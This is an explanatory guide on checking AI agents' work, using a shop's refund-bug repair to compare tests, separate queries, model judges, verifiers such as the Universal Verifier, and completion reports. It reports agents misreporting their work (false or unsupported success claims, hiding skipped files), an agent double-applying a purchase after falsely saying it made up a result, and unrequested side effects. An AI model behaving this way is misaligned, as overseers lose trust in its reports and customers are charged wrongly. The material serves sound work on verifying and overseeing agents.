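The shop's policy is to refund customers the full price they paid, to the cent, and to correct any underpayment within 14 days. The fault affected 120 refunds, and the shop owes $58.20 in total.

| What must be true | Evidence that it isn't | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| New refunds include the cents | The code returns $18 for a refund of $18.75 | Tests |
| The repair changes only the refund calculation | An edit somewhere else | Reading the diff |
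| Refund totals match the prices paid, and no other customer's records have changed | A wrong total, or a change to another record | Comparing the records before and after |
| The agent sent each payment once | Two payments for the same refund | Reading the log of writes |
| The note describes the policy correctly | A sentence the policy doesn't support | Checking the citation |

The tests would catch a repair that rounds $18.75 up to $19, but they would miss the damage if the agent had changed a rounding function that the sales tax code also uses. A reviewer can see that edit in the diff and then find out what else depends on the function.

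The record comparison needs a list of expected payments, and it can miss errors if the agent made that list. Suppose the agent searches only for card refunds, overlooks 15 that went to gift cards, pays the other 105 correctly, and reports that it has finished. A comparison with the agent's own list would find nothing wrong, but a separate query that subtracts each refund from the price paid would find all 120.

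The log can reveal a payment that the agent sent twice and then reversed, even when the totals are right. If the agent's note wrongly promises to correct underpayments "within 7 days", comparing it with the current policy would catch the mistake.

Even if every check passes, a customer's bank may later reject a payment that the payment provider accepted, for example because the card account is closed. The shop can look for this in the provider's settlement report a week later. Customers' reactions are harder to check. An unexpected 75 cents and an email about it can look like a scam, and the shop may never hear from customers who thought so.

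### Fitting the check to the claim

The same procedure works for other jobs. The table includes *computer-use agents*, which operate software through the screen by clicking and typing as a person would.

| Agent | Claim | Fitting check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | The fault is gone | A test that failed before the repair and passes after it | Inputs the test doesn't use |
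| Coding | Nothing else broke | The older tests and a reading of the diff | Behaviour that no test runs and the diff doesn't show |
| Research | The source supports this sentence | Comparing the sentence with the saved page | Whether the source is right and up to date |
| Research | The report answers the question | A list of required facts from separate research | Facts that are missing from the list too |
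| Customer service | The records are right | Comparing the final records with the expected ones | What the agent told the customer |
| Customer service | The customer agreed first | Reading the trace | Whether the customer understood |
| Computer use | The order went through | Looking it up in the seller's records | Extra purchases or sign-ups elsewhere |
| Computer use | The agent did nothing extra | Searching the screenshots for side effects | Changes that never appeared on the screen |

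### Checks that fail for different reasons

A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured separately how much it helps to change the checking model and the data it reads. In their simulation, agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure. An action went ahead only if two checks approved it.

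| Second check | Unsafe actions that both checks approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same data source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same data source | 62.9% |
| Same model, separate data source | 33.3% |
| Different model, separate data source | 22.9% |

If someone withdraws permission for a change but a stored copy of the data still shows the change as approved, adding more models to a vote won't reveal the withdrawal if they all read that copy. In the refund task, a second model that reads the agent's list of 105 payments similarly depends on that list being correct, but the separate query does not.

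A separate source helps only if it is correct and the checker can use it. When every source was out of date, the most varied pair of checks still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. In another test, on questions about financial tables, a separate source gave no advantage because the models were too weak to use it. All the checking models were small, so larger ones may have quite different error rates.

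### When a model judge helps

Anthropic recommends using programs as graders where possible and model judges where necessary. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a guide for developers, reserves judges for decisions that are "expensive or awkward to encode in deterministic code". In the refund task, a program can add up the payments, but a person or a model has to read the note to decide whether a customer would understand it.

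*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) shows the risk of using a model judge where a rule would do. The researchers planted one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each of 24 files of evidence about computer networks. Two model judges accepted all 24. A small program rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean files. The researchers had written the program to catch exactly these kinds of defect, so its perfect score was expected.

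Some precautions make judges more dependable. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" and using a separate judge for each quality being assessed. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, the judge must quote evidence for every ruling, and a program checks that each quotation exists. If the judge can't decide on a check, the run gets no score. As with citations in a report, a real quotation may still not support the ruling.

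### A verifier for computer-use agents

A checker of computer-use agents may have only the agent's actions and a long series of screenshots as evidence. In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues described the Universal Verifier, a model-based system for checking these agents. It writes criteria from the task alone, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and scores the run both with and without the screenshots. If a claim looks fine in the agent's text but conflicts with a screenshot, the agent may have made it up.

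The system scores process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for doing each part of the task well. The outcome score is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

A wrong answer is easy to miss when the work behind it looks good. An agent asked to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions set all the right filters, but then chose a car that was not the cheapest in the results. One person labelling the runs was inclined to accept the answer until the verifier flagged the cheaper car.

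The verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass, which can lower both the outcome score and the process score. In one run, the user only wanted to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, but the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. Such a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, and it lowers the process score by an amount that depends on how serious it is.

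The researchers compared the verifier with two older ones on 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled. These are the results for outcome:

| Verifier and model | Wrong runs accepted | Correct runs rejected | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
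| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The annotators agreed with each other about as much, at 0.53 to 0.57. On process, the verifier's agreement with people was 0.43, and people's agreement with each other was 0.36 to 0.45. On another 140 runs, labelled by in-house experts, the verifier accepted 1% of wrong runs and rejected 32% of correct ones. The team had used those 140 runs to develop the verifier, so the 8% is the safer estimate.

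At these rates, a pass multiplies the odds that a run is correct by almost nine. But the verifier rejects nearly a third of correct runs, so its rejections need rechecking. Some of those rejections may have been justified. After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 of their own outcome verdicts, 31 from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes or deferred to a confident explanation.

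### Turning several verdicts into one

Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders. In *weighted* scoring, the combined score must reach a threshold. In *binary* scoring, every grader must pass. A *hybrid* makes some graders mandatory and scores the rest.

Anthropic also gives two sample sets of graders. One is for an agent fixing a login system that accepts empty passwords. It includes two required tests, a model judge for code quality, and tools that scan the code for errors and security problems. Other graders check that the security log records a blocked login and that the agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests. Anthropic included this many graders to show the range, and says that tests and a model judge are usually enough.

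In one sketch of the checks for a refund task, a judge looks for empathy, a clear explanation and answers based on the policy the agent looked up. The records must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund of no more than $100, and the conversation must take no more than ten turns. Taken literally, these checks would pass an agent that refunded $10 for a $40 kettle. A real set would also need to check that the agent refunded the exact amount for the correct order and changed nothing else.

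The most detailed example of all-must-pass scoring is in a benchmark of 555 customer service and sales tasks from the software company Salesforce. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, use six families of checks:

- *Expected actions*: the agent made the required tool calls, the required number of times.
- *Arguments*: the calls contained the right details, such as the account and amount.
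- *Order*: required steps came in the right sequence.
- *Response*: the agent told the customer what it should have, according to a model judge.
- *Target state*: the final records have the required values.
- *Forbidden actions, arguments or state*: the agent didn't attempt anything prohibited or change protected records.

Each task uses only the families of checks that apply to it. In one task, a customer paid $15.50 and was due 155 loyalty points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the purchase correctly. When the customer pressed it for more details, it wrongly said it had made up the earlier result, then ran the purchase again. The checks of actions, arguments, order and response all passed. Only the check of the final records failed, because the customer had 310 points.

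Four of the five checks passed, so an equally weighted average would give this run 80%, and a team with an 80% threshold would have accepted a double charge. Averaging lets good work on one requirement make up for failure on another. That is reasonable when the failure is minor, such as a slightly clumsy sentence, but not when it is as serious as charging a customer twice.

Banerjee and colleagues tested 16 systems. Of the 6,432 runs with a response check, 650 passed it but failed overall, most often because the agent had left out a required operation. Respecting prohibitions is also weak evidence of success on its own, because an agent that does nothing will usually respect them all. On tasks with prohibitions, agents respected every one in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%.

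Requiring every check to pass doesn't catch violations of requirements that nobody wrote down. Only 200 of the 555 tasks include checks on any records, and only 45 protect particular records from change. When the researchers took a run with a correct purchase and added an unrequested $1 transfer between two accounts, the run still passed because the task had no check on those balances.

The refund task suits a mix of mandatory checks and scoring. The tests and the checks on the payments, the log and the facts in the note should all be mandatory. A model judge can score the note's tone, and a low score can prompt a rewrite of the note without marking the repayments as a failure.

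### When more checking does harm

Each added check takes time and may reject good work. If a run must pass five checks, and each independently rejects 5% of correct runs, about 23% of correct runs will fail. Banerjee and colleagues examined 592 failed runs by six agents and found that 110 failed only because of the model judge. In a separate sample, the judge rejected 51 replies, and both human raters accepted four of them. The raters never both rejected a reply that the judge had accepted.

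Better checks can reduce the number of wrong verdicts. In *CoworkerBench*, a failed check counts against the agent only if the agent could have known what to do, was able to do it, and faced the situation being checked in that run. For each task, the benchmark also tests its checks on one correct run and about seven deliberately wrong ones. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for computer-use agents, makes several passes over a run and gives no verdict if they disagree. It wrongly failed fewer runs than a majority vote did, but someone has to review the undecided runs.

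Checking every answer with a poor verifier can leave more errors than checking none. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers that vote on answers. In one case in ten, something misleads most of the workers. If the same thing always misleads the verifier too, checking every answer leaves 11.8% of them wrong, compared with 11.6% without any checking. Checking only the answers with the closest votes, about 8% of cases, lowers the error rate to 10.4%.

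A team deciding whether to add a check can estimate how much time it would take to catch each mistake. In the earlier illustration of two independent checks, 17 of every 100 runs that passed the first were wrong. The second would reject about 12 of those, along with four of the 83 correct ones. If a person needs ten minutes to sort out each rejection, catching a mistake takes about 13 minutes of work. That time is well spent on preventing a double payment, but probably not on catching a typing error in an internal draft.

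The decision also depends on how easily the shop can undo a mistake. It can restore the old refund code within minutes, so tests and a quick reading of the diff may be enough. Recovering money from customers is slow and annoys them, so the shop should compare the planned payments with its separate list before sending any money. The shop can't take back an email once a customer has read it, so a person should read the email before the shop sends it.

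One check is enough when it covers everything that matters, or when a mistake would be easy to notice and undo. Zheng and colleagues also tested their methods on a working database with 216 attempted changes, many under deliberately created faults. They used a *guard*, a condition that the database checks in the same step as the change, so nothing can happen between the check and the action.

| Checks used | Unsafe changes | Tasks completed safely |
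|---|---|---|
| Guard covering some of the conditions | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| The same guard and two model checks | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| Guard covering every condition | 0% | 81.0% |

The model checks prevented most of the unsafe changes that the partial guard had allowed, but they also halved the amount of work completed. The complete guard prevented all of those changes without reducing the work completed. The shop could use a complete guard for the repayments by setting the database to reject any payment that would take the total refund above the price paid. That rule would stop overpayments and duplicates, but it would not identify customers the agent had missed.

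### What a completion report should contain

The agent's own summary isn't reliable enough to be the manager's only account of what happened after the checks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The work behind such claims was often real. One agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", meaning that a particular proposed change included it. The agent had uploaded the fix, but the project had merged that change more than an hour before the fix existed.

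Agents also fail to report work they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs, depending on the model, agents claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

Agents' admissions of incomplete work seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, found nine final reports with unsupported claims, and all nine said the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that checkers should spend most of their time on claims of success.

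Yang and colleagues recommend stating, with each claim of success, the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then be rewarded for reporting almost nothing.

For the refund task, such a report could have three parts. The "verified" entries should come directly from the check results, not from the agent's memory of them.

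> **Verified**
>
> - **Code:** Version 812 passes all 46 refund tests. The $18.75 test failed on version 811. The diff changes one line, in the refund calculation.
> - **Payments:** After payments totalling $58.20, all 120 underpaid refunds matched the prices paid at 15:10 on 4 December. The expected amounts came from a separate query of the orders. No other customer's records had changed.
> - **Payment log:** There are 120 payments, with no duplicates or reversals up to 15:10.
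> - **Note:** Both statements about the policy match the version on the shop's website on 4 December. The manager read the note before the shop sent it.
>
> **Assumed**
>
> - The fault began on 1 November. Nobody searched earlier refunds.
> - The prices in the order records are correct.
>
> **Not checked**
>
> - Whether customers' banks have credited the payments (the settlement report is due on 11 December)
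> - Whether customers read the note, understood it or mistook it for a scam
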